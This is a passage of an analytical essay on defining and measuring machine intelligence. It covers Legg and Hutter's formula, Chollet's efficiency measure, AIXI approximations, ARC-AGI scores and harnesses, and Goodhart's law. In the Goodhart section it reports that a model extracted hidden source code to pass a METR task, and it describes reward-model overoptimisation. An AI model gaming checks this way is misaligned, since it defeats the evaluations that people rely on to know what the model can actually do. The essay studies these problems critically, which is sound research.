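Nobody can calculate Υ, and faster computers would not help. Calculating it requires finding the shortest program that describes each environment, which means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which ones do. By Bridgman's original standard, the formula is not an operational definition, because nobody can carry out the procedure it specifies.

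Legg and Hutter defend keeping the definition of intelligence separate from any benchmark by comparing it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although no finite set of tests can check for every regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good argument for the separation, but it means that a practical test only estimates the quantity in the definition, so each test needs its own evidence of validity.

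An earlier test, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo's C-test from the late 1990s, avoided the problem by using a different kind of complexity. The test asks people or programs to continue sequences of letters. It measures a sequence's complexity by the running time as well as the length of a program that generates it, which makes the complexity computable. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because two sequences alternate. Legg and Hutter liked the C-test but objected that it only requires test-takers to observe, not to explore or act on the world. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a C-test that uses language models as its reference point.

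Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted an interactive test for any biological or artificial system, whatever its level of intelligence or speed of thought. They called it an anytime test because the tester can stop at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate as the test goes on. The test environments therefore had to respond immediately, separate good agents from bad ones, and be balanced so that their scores could be combined fairly.

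Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test also adjusts the complexity of its environments to the agent's level, because simple environments reveal little about a capable agent, while complex ones take a lot of time and may be too hard for a weak one. They gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had. They described four versions of the test, with and without the anytime feature and with and without taking the agent's speed into account.

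*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) compared people with AI algorithms on early tests of this kind. Legg and Veness describe a related experiment that used tiny worlds with three, six or nine states. People did no better than Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward each action has led to in each state. They suspected that the worlds' random patterns suited algorithms better than people. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing signals from human senses. Someone who treats the formula as a stipulated definition could accept the result, but it is evidence against the test if the test is supposed to measure what people ordinarily call intelligence.

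Legg and Veness estimated Υ more directly, by sampling. They generated programs by choosing bits at random, so each extra bit made a program half as likely to come up. This roughly reproduces the weights in the formula without the need to calculate K. Each program served as an environment, and an agent's score was its average reward over many of them. The reference machine was based on BF, a programming language with only eight instructions. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They ran the rest twice, the second time with rewards and punishments swapped, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

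They then tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 samples. With 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents ranked as expected. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, an agent that ignored its observations and chose the action with the best average reward, several versions of Q-learning, and a practical approximation to AIXI. With fewer turns, the approximation to AIXI did less well relative to the others because it learned slowly. Small changes to the reference machine did not change the results qualitatively.

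These results are encouraging but modest. Legg and Veness tried only one reference machine, BF, apart from minor variations. All six agents were small programs, so their ranking is weak evidence of how people or language models would score on the test. "As expected" means that the scores agreed with the researchers' existing opinions about which algorithms were more intelligent. Boring had used a similar check, accepting new tests only if they correlated with the old ones.

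The formula has lasted better as an ideal than as a test. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it as a hypothetical measure of general and superhuman AI. Because the paper treats intelligence as a continuum, it doesn't need to specify the exact score at which a system would count as either.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter's measure does not depend on how an agent acquired its skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that this history is essential, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer the same about a machine whose programmers wrote the skill in.

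Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. He separates the intelligent system from the skill program it produces. If an algorithm trains a neural network to play a game, the algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. High skill belongs to the network and is not in itself intelligence. With slightly simplified notation, the version of his formula for reaching a sufficient level of skill is:

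I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ ω · θ · Σ_C p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

The scope is the set of tasks that the tester values and the system can learn. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and ω is the value of solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that ends in success, and p(C) is its probability. A system that learns a task only half the time therefore gets partial credit for it.

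The remaining terms all use Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet starts with the shortest program that would solve the task and asks how much of it each source of information supplies.

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | Share of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies | 20 bits, or 0.2 |
| Experience (E) | Relevant information in the training that the system has not yet absorbed, added up over all the steps | 80 bits, or 0.8 |
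| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | Share of the solution still missing from the starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training | 40 bits, or 0.4 |

If ω, θ and the probability of success are all 1, this system scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4. A slower learner might need to see much of the same material again to learn it. With 140 bits of experience, it would score 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.4) = 0.25. A quick learner's score doesn't fall if the lessons continue after it has learned everything in them, because they contain nothing new to it.

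Generalisation difficulty, the least intuitive term, is defined in Chollet's formula as the part of the solution that the training program leaves unexplained. His wording describes it as the part that the program does explain, but his examples fit the formula. In one example, a system has to label points on a line, and learns during training that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", which wrongly labels the next point, −0.1, as false. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. Chollet thinks intelligence involves keeping information that may turn out to be useful later. A system that produced only the shortest program consistent with its training could succeed only at tasks with a generalisation difficulty of zero.

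### Where the two formulas disagree

In an example with invented figures, one program has played three video games for the equivalent of thousands of years, and another system learns each game in an afternoon. The games are the only environments, and each has a complexity of 2 bits and therefore a weight of 1/4. The trained program earns a reward of 0.9 in every game. The quick learner earns 0.6 because it loses some points while learning.

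| | Trained program | Quick learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in each game | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Legg and Hutter's measure | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Priors plus experience | 10 | 1 |
| Chollet's ratio, GD / (P + E) | 0.005 | 0.4 |

Legg and Hutter's measure ranks the trained program first because the formula does not count the thousands of years of play. They also suggested letting agents train on sample environments before the test. Chollet's ratio ranks the quick learner first, with a score 80 times as high. Strictly, the low score belongs to the algorithm that trained the program. That algorithm needed far more information, and its training covered so many situations that little was left to generalise to. The program's extra skill does not raise the algorithm's score if both systems pass the threshold for solving the games.

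The disagreement would shrink if the test included many unfamiliar environments. An agent has to learn quickly to earn much reward in those, so Legg and Hutter's full measure also favours quick learners to some extent. The two formulas disagree most when the agent has already trained on the environments that account for most of the total weight.

Block's imaginary machine, which has a stored reply for every conversation, is the extreme case. Legg and Hutter say they would not care if a very high-scoring agent used a gigantic look-up table, because it could still solve a huge range of problems. Such a machine would score close to zero on Chollet's formula, since it starts with the answers and has nothing to learn.

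Neither answer is a mathematical mistake. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which offers another formula based on Kolmogorov complexity, considers the objection that it has merely redefined the word, and replies that there is no agreed definition to depart from. That is reasonable, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer one formula to another. The choice is easier with a purpose in mind. A company that wants those three games played well should buy the trained program, while one that expects a different game every week should want the quick learner.

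### Objections to Chollet's formula

Legg and Hutter had already considered definitions that include efficiency, and they disliked them. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a strong objection to dividing by brain size or the amount of computation, but it has less force against Chollet, whose main formula counts information. If two doctors are equally good, people may well think the one who needed half as much teaching is more intelligent.

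A more serious difficulty is that nobody can measure the quantities in Chollet's formula. As in Legg and Hutter's formula, Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed and depends on a reference machine. The formula also requires the shortest program that solves each task, which nobody knows for chess, let alone for holding a conversation. To measure experience, a tester would have to calculate how much information about that program each piece of training data could have provided, given what the system had already absorbed. Hours of practice or words of training text are easy to count, but they can't replace this quantity because much of the data may be irrelevant or repetitive.

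Priors are hard to separate from learning ability, even without the mathematics. The brain mechanisms that let people find their way around a room might count as knowledge of space or as an ability to learn about it, and Chollet admits that the line between the two is subjective.

Chollet's practical solution is to control priors instead of measuring them. He proposed that a test for people and machines should assume only the knowledge humans have from birth. Drawing on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, he listed a basic understanding of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Such a test avoids language and learned symbols, even arrows. His benchmark of abstract puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), follows this plan. But psychologists have not settled what humans know from birth, as he acknowledges, and a tester can't easily confirm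 that a machine starts with nothing more.

The scope of Chollet's definition is also tied to humans. He calls the values in his formula subjective, and says that a test of humanlike intelligence should give no value to tasks irrelevant to human experience. If the tester gave four-dimensional mazes a value of zero, a system that quickly learned to navigate them would gain nothing. Chollet thus gives up Albus's hope of a single definition for everything from an insect to Einstein. He accepts this limitation because he claims only to offer a useful guide for research, and allows that other definitions may suit other purposes.

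Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid favouring humans, but choosing a reference machine still involves deciding whether to favour environments like ours. Legg and Veness used a very simple machine, and many of the environments it produced from programs of about 30 symbols looked incomprehensible to them. They suggested that a more complex machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that likely environments would resemble real ones. A high score would then be a better indication of how useful an agent would be to people, but the test would favour agents suited to the world people live in.

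## Whether a definition is enough to build a general system

Someone designing a bridge can calculate how much weight each design would carry and keep changing the design until the figure is high enough. A formula for intelligence seems to promise the same for AI. If engineers could calculate how intelligent any program was, they could search for the program with the highest score, perhaps without understanding how it worked. The argument has five steps:

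1. A procedure or formula can define intelligence.
2. The definition gives every system a score.
3. Engineers can compute the score cheaply enough to guide a search.
4. The search will find systems with high scores.
5. Those systems will be generally intelligent.

The first step is easy because anyone can stipulate a definition. Legg and Hutter's formula, which adds up an agent's rewards over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones, also passes the second step, at least in theory. It is a good test of the other steps because a short argument leads from the definition to the best possible agent.

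### AIXI, the agent that the formula picks out

Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence multiplies an agent's reward in each environment by that environment's weight and adds up the results. If an environment were drawn at random, with probabilities proportional to these weights, the sum would equal the agent's expected reward, apart from a constant factor. On this definition, the most intelligent agent is therefore the one that has the highest expected reward when it does not know which environment it is in.

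Decision theory has a standard recipe for such cases, which is to work out the expected reward of every possible plan and start on the best one. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI follows this recipe. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice of action at time t as:

a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{o_t r_t} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} [r_t + … + r_{t+m}] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

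The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be producing the agent's world. It must reproduce every observation and reward so far, as well as those in the imagined future. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), and shorter programs count for more. The square brackets contain the total reward in that imagined future, which extends m steps beyond the present one. Each Σ over o and r adds up the results that an action might have, and each "max" means that the agent will choose its best action at that step. "Arg max" gives the action that begins the best plan.

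Suppose that only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, and that it has one move left, in which it can press a left or a right button. According to the first program, which is 3 bits long, left pays 0.2 and right pays nothing. According to the second, which is 5 bits long, left pays nothing and right pays 1. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32:

left: 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.025

right: 1 × 1/32 ≈ 0.031

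AIXI presses right, although the first program is four times as likely to be correct. If AIXI had more moves and pressing right gave no reward, the second program would no longer fit the history and would drop out of the sum, which is the only learning procedure AIXI needs.

One reason nobody can run AIXI is that some of the programs in its sum may run forever, the same problem that makes Legg and Hutter's formula incomputable. A computer could keep improving its estimate of the sum but could never confirm that it was close enough. *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) identifies the weights in this sum as the main difficulty, and quotes Hutter's view that AIXI can still serve as a "gold standard" for research.

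Limiting the length and running time of the programs makes the calculation possible but still impractical. A 100-bit string is only about as long as a dozen typed characters, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them. A computer that tried a billion billion every second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action.

The other obstacle is planning. In the version of noughts and crosses that Veness and colleagues used, the agent has 9 possible actions and 19,683 possible observations. Ignoring rewards, this gives 177,147 possible pairs of an action and an observation, and about 31 billion possible sequences of two such pairs.

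### What the approximation achieved

Veness and colleagues replaced both impossible parts with practical approximations. Their agent considers only rules that predict the next bit from at most the 96 most recent bits, rather than all programs. It combines a vast number of these rules using context tree weighting, an existing method for predicting sequences that favours simple rules. The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, a method already used in Go programs, which samples some futures at random and spends more time on the promising ones instead of considering all possible plans.

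The agent came close to the best possible play on eight small problems without being given the rules of any of them. In the cheese maze, a simulated mouse sees only which neighbouring squares are walls, so several places look the same. In the extended tiger problem, the agent sits in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other gold. It can listen for the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before opening a door.

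| Problem | Turns of experience | Planning time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses, against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

A ninth, much larger problem was a version of the video game Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ states, in which the agent could not see the whole maze. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

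This is an achievement for a single design, which matched or beat two competing general learners on every problem where the researchers compared them. But half a million turns is a lot of practice for noughts and crosses, and the researchers chose separate settings for each problem, such as how many steps to look ahead. They also had to add random exploration, which AIXI doesn't need. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, because in such data the most recent bits are a poor guide to what comes next.

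The definition specified what an ideal agent would do, and researchers approximated it with methods that others had invented for other purposes. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) presents a later version that makes it easier for people to add background knowledge. This is sensible engineering, but it means people supply by hand some of the knowledge that the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

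### A goal is not a method

Perhaps AIXI fails only because its goal is so broad. Chess has a narrow one, and its rules settle exactly what counts as winning. A short program could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end and working backwards. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how much work that would take. He assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs of moves gives:

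(10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰

A computer that followed a trillion games every second would need about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ years to choose its first move.

Shannon proposed that a chess program look only a few moves ahead and score the resulting position. A queen was worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The total is a proxy target, a measurable quantity that the program maximises in place of what its designer wants. A higher total usually means a better chance of winning, but a program that counts only pieces may capture a queen and lose to a checkmate just beyond the last move it considered.

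Much later, a program learned chess from wins, losses and draws alone. AlphaZero, which Google's laboratory DeepMind announced in 2017, received the rules but no piece values, and reached superhuman strength by playing 44 million games against itself. For chess, an exact goal that a computer could easily check was enough of a target, but it didn't provide a method for reaching it. Checkmate was defined just as exactly in Shannon's day, but since then hardware had changed and researchers had invented neural networks, tree search and a way to train one with the other.

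### Learning from checked answers

DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, extended this approach beyond games. Its developers started with a model already trained on an enormous amount of text and gave it problems, mainly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and training made those that scored above their average more likely and the others less likely.

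If 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Each right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. If all 16 are wrong, every answer is average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a starting model that occasionally succeeds.

With this training alone, an early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. It also began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps. The crude target of a correct final answer was enough to produce these changes, although nobody had defined reasoning for the model or shown it how to check its work.

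*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, describes a limit to this success. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field when the underlying model knows enough about the field and something supplies exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics and much of programming meet both conditions. Patient care doesn't meet the second, because results can take months and people may disagree about which result would have been best. A definition that gave an exact score for general intelligence would remove that limit only if the score could be computed as easily as a sum can be checked.

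### The ARC-AGI record

Chollet's benchmarks are the best test of whether a definition of intelligence can guide engineering, because he designed the first one alongside his definition. In ARC-AGI-1, a system must use a few pairs of coloured grids to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations.

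Over the next few years, developers raised scores on most benchmarks by training larger models on more text, but this barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1. Those scores rose sharply only with OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reasoned before answering. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper credits the benchmark with identifying the change when no other did. This is good evidence that a definition can show researchers what is missing, but weaker evidence that the definition led to the solution, since step-by-step reasoning began in 2022 as a way to improve language models in general. The prize competitions had a more direct effect. In 2024, teams competing for over $1 million reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in each new puzzle.

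ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The score for each level depends on how many actions the system takes compared with a human playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the reward for beating the person.

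The best score at ARC-AGI-3's release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The first version of the paper had given the same model 0.25%, as reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the record had risen to 7.8% and then to 30.2%, with Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's new model.

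The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Standard harness is the better basis for comparing companies, while the Provider Adapter harness may be closer to how customers use the model. As with METR's time horizons, a score for GPT-6 Astra is incomplete without the procedure that produced it, so the second step of the argument requires deciding how much of the harness counts as part of the system.

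OpenAI had raised the same issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was 7.8%. That is a nearly fivefold increase, not the tripling in the title, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in reply, accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use but rejected software that contains knowledge of the benchmark.

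His distinction matters because a harness can contain much of the intelligence. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed on a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% either way. The strategy the researchers had worked out didn't transfer to that game.

Testing Astra at maximum effort with the Standard harness cost about $26,000. At that price, a search that tested a million candidate models would cost $26 billion. Developers avoid this by training on large numbers of cheap problems and running the full benchmark only occasionally. Training therefore mostly optimizes for a substitute for the benchmark, which is itself a substitute for the definition.

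Chollet's formula divides by a system's prior knowledge and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions during the game. A model that had practised on a million similar games would get the same score as one that had never seen any, if both made the same moves. Computation between moves doesn't affect the score either. The foundation tries to limit the effect of practice by keeping most of the games private and making them unlike the public ones, but it can't measure how much practice a company's model has had.

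### When high scorers are not intelligent

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defines beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency, on average, in private games that the system has never seen. Astra's score of 99.9% almost meets that definition, and ARC Prize says that the model took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the benchmark's creators do not claim that Astra is AGI, so they reject the last step of the argument as applied to their own score. They define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of grid games samples only a small part of that.

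Goodhart's law gives a general reason to distrust that step. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply the law to exam results, hospital waiting times and AI benchmarks. A measure becomes less informative once people try to improve their results on it.

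Part of the effect is plain statistics. Suppose that a system's score is the sum of its general ability and some skill specific to the test, and that the two are unrelated and normally distributed. For a system that scores above average, the best estimate of its ability is:

ability above average = score above average × Var(ability) / [Var(ability) + Var(test skill)]

Var, the variance, measures how much a quantity differs from one system to another. If ability and test skill have equal variances, a system that scores 40 points above average is probably only 20 points above average in ability. If some developers then train for the test, and the variance of test skill rises to three times that of ability, the same 40 points indicate only 10, so a high score on the same test is weaker evidence of ability.

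Strong optimisation can do worse and reduce the thing that people wanted. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then selected a language model's answers by the imitators' ratings. When they picked the best of a growing number of answers, the large model's own rating followed the curve:

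R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the imitator. With the invented values α = 2 and β = 0.5, the true rating rises to 2 at d = 2 and falls back to zero at d = 4, while the imitator's rating keeps rising. Partly for this reason, DeepSeek's developers avoided learned judges when they trained R1-Zero. Automatic checks are harder to exploit, but they have loopholes too. METR found, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code to pass a task.

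It is hard to tell how much of the ARC-AGI record comes from test-specific skill. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on the earlier puzzles, the model's reasoning referred to green and magenta by the numbers that ARC files use for them, although the prompt contained no reference to ARC or its colour code. Its training data had evidently included similar puzzles. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, have trained models on so many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2 that the models hardly need to adapt to new ones.

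The rise on ARC-AGI-3 has at least two possible explanations. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to better reasoning, and described it translating games into algebra. The other explanation is specialised practice, since Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model whose developers could have known the format in advance. According to The Decoder, a researcher who tested it on his own private puzzle games found much smaller gains over the previous model, Opus 4.8. When a game combined familiar rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. One small private benchmark can't settle the question, but specialised practice would produce this pattern.

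A much smaller program is a clearer counterexample to the last step, because nobody would call it generally intelligent, whatever its score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, far smaller than a leading language model. The company trained it from scratch on ARC data in about four hours on one graphics processor, and reports that it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grids.

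A defender of the argument can correctly answer that these are faults of narrow tests. Legg and Hutter's full formula covers every computable environment, so a specialist has no untested computable environment to fail in. But this breadth also makes the formula impossible to compute. Sampling fewer environments makes the score easier to compute but also easier to raise by specialised training, so a change that helps the third step of the argument tends to weaken the fifth.

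### Breadth from predicting the next word

The systems with the broadest abilities were first trained on a task that nobody had proposed as a definition of intelligence. These systems, called language models, learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. After each prediction, training makes the word that came next a little more likely. OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after this training alone. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time and four-digit numbers about a quarter of the time.

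Prediction can lead to such varied abilities because text is varied. A model that has to continue a chemistry lesson, a detective story and a column of sums will make fewer errors if it learns some chemistry, psychology and arithmetic. It is still trained to improve a single number, and unlike a score for intelligence, that number is very easy to compute, because the training text already contains the correct next word.

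Prediction is also equivalent to compression, the task of storing data in as few bits as possible. A good compressor gives short codes to likely words and long codes to unlikely ones, and the ideal length is:

bits = −log₂(probability of the word)

If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2, storing that word takes 1 bit. If the probability is 1/16, it takes 4 bits. A model that predicts better therefore compresses better, and next-word training in effect minimises the size of the compressed text.

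Some researchers think that understanding something means finding a short description of it, as a physicist does when replacing a table of planetary positions with a law. AIXI's preference for short programs reflects the same idea. Since 2006, Hutter has funded a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia because he thinks better compression requires more intelligence.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues tested whether language models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. For about 30 models, they compared average scores on 12 benchmarks with the number of bits per character each model needed to encode recent text in three areas: general knowledge, programming and mathematics. In each area the correlation was about −0.95, so models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear. Compression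 accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores.

That is a strong result for such a simple measure, but the models tested share broadly the same design and kind of training. The winning programs in Hutter's prize compress Wikipedia extremely well and can do little else, so good compression does not guarantee general ability in a program built for compression. The correlation also leaves out the effects of later training. R1-Zero learned to solve competition problems because its developers rewarded correct answers, a different target from predicting text.

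In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger apply the compression view without a neural network. Their program looks for the simplest rules that reproduce the examples in each ARC puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 set using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. The program uses compression only to choose between rules, so it also needs a search to find candidate rules and built-in patterns to keep the search short.

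Language models are the best evidence that engineers can achieve breadth without first defining intelligence. The engineers needed a training target that was easy to compute, hard to satisfy by a trick and connected with many abilities. Definitions are still useful, because a low prediction error did not show whether GPT-3 could add. Researchers found that out by testing it on sums, and they chose their tests based on some idea of what an intelligent system should do. Prediction was also not enough for every task, since purely predictive models performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

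### Whether reward is enough

David Silver, who helped build the approximation to AIXI, later proposed a different source of generality. In *Reward is enough* (2021), he, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton suggested that intelligence and its abilities arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that wants as much food as possible has to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried the nuts and keep them from other squirrels. Nobody has to specify perception, memory and social understanding as separate goals.

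On this view, the exact reward matters little. Silver and colleagues suggested that an agent might develop sophisticated abilities even if it earned a point for each round pebble it collected, because collecting them in a complicated enough world could involve tools, transport and negotiation. If they are right, engineers need a demanding world and a powerful enough learning method, but not a definition of intelligence or a test for it.

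The argument depends mostly on the last condition. Silver and colleagues offered no guarantee about how much experience such an agent would need, and evolution took billions of years to produce squirrels. Their hypothesis explains why a successful learner might develop abilities, but a learner that needs a million years of random movement to collect its first pebble will never get started. ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately created a similar problem. Apart from some introductory levels, they wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. At that rate, solving five levels in a row by luck would take about 10²⁰ attempts.

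Other critics doubt that one number can express what people want. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that agents often have several objectives, such as speed and safety, whose relative importance changes. An agent that keeps these objectives separate can adjust their weights later, whereas combining them into one reward fixes the weights in advance. Silver and colleagues had argued that a single reward can still represent such a trade-off. They are right once someone has chosen the trade-off, but choosing it is much of the difficulty.

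Abel and colleagues, including Singh and Precup, proved a more formal limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). In a similar example, an agent turns left or right in each of two rooms, and its reward depends only on the room and the direction. Its owner wants it to turn left in both rooms or right in both. If both of these policies earn the maximum reward, left and right must be equally good in each room. Turning left in one room and right in the other then also earns the maximum, so no such reward can express what the owner wants. A reward that can depend on the agent's earlier actions, as in AIXI's environments, avoids this problem. The result therefore limits a common kind of reward but does not refute the wider hypothesis.

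### How much precision research needs

Chollet gives the strongest case for a definition. He suggests that AI may have succeeded mainly at narrow tasks because those were the only tasks researchers could specify exactly. A precise definition of general intelligence would give researchers a feedback signal for the larger goal and help them recognise a promising idea before it had any practical use. He does not think the signal is enough by itself. He warns that optimising a single measure encourages shortcuts, and points out that winning entries in machine-learning competitions are often too specialised to use on the real problem.

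In 2013, MIRI argued that a precise definition could come later, citing the self-driving car and examples from mathematics. People used numbers for thousands of years before mathematicians gave them a modern definition, and used the square root of −1 for about two centuries before they understood what it meant. MIRI still adopted a rough working definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the power to achieve goals in many areas divided by the resources used. Language models support the claim that a precise definition can come later, since they became broadly useful while researchers were still arguing about the definition. But a rough definition does little to help decide whether 62.7% or 99.9% is the better measure of Astra.

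In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang doubts that anyone avoids defining intelligence. Even researchers who call the debate over definitions a waste of time choose goals and tests, and those choices amount to a working definition. He distinguishes projects by what they try to copy: the brain's structure, human behaviour, the ability to solve hard problems, separate functions such as learning and planning, or a general principle of rational action. Unlike many people, Wang thinks these projects lead to different results, because a design decision that helps with one aim may be irrelevant or harmful to another.

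Wang agrees that a definition alone cannot solve the engineering problems. His own definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, would lead engineers in a different direction from Legg and Hutter's. Legg and Hutter can treat limits on computation as an obstacle to approximating the ideal agent. For Wang, intelligence consists of coping with those limits, so an agent with unlimited computing power would have no need for it.

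## What makes one faculty separate from another

Some of the AI projects on Wang's list try to reproduce separate mental functions. Anyone who takes that route assumes that the functions really are separate, as do people who call intelligence a collection of faculties. Two abilities can be separate in at least four senses:

1. Scores on them vary independently, so being good at one does not predict being good at the other.
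2. Someone can lose one and keep the other.
3. Different parts of the brain or program do the work.
4. Training can improve one and leave the other unchanged.

The grip strengths of a person's two hands are separate in most of these senses but not all. Someone with a strong left hand almost always has a strong right hand, so the scores are strongly correlated. But each hand uses different muscles, breaking the left wrist doesn't weaken the right hand, and exercising one hand strengthens the other only a little.

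Knowing Spanish and knowing Japanese are separate faculties by some criteria but not by others. Among English speakers, skill in one predicts little about skill in the other, and a Japanese course doesn't improve anyone's Spanish. But largely the same brain areas handle both, and a stroke that destroys those areas usually damages both languages.

| | Left and right grip | Spanish and Japanese |
|---|---|---|
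| Scores vary independently | No | Largely |
| A person can lose one alone | Yes | Usually not |
| Different parts do the work | Yes | Mostly not |
| Training can improve one alone | Mostly | Yes |

People who argue about whether intelligence is one thing often mean different things by "separate." Correlated test scores are evidence that two abilities are not independent, while a patient who has lost one ability and kept the other shows that one can be lost without the other. Both can be true of the same two abilities.

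### Gall's faculties and Fodor's modules

Philosophers also distinguish between horizontal and vertical faculties. Horizontal faculties, such as memory and judgement, work on any subject. A vertical faculty deals with one subject, such as music or number, and has its own memory and judgement. Plato and Aristotle divided the mind into horizontal faculties. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the vertical division to Franz Joseph Gall, a physician who worked in Vienna around 1800. On Gall's view, someone can remember tunes but forget faces because separate faculties store them. The ten abilities on which Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 include both kinds, since mathematics is vertical and memory storage is horizontal.

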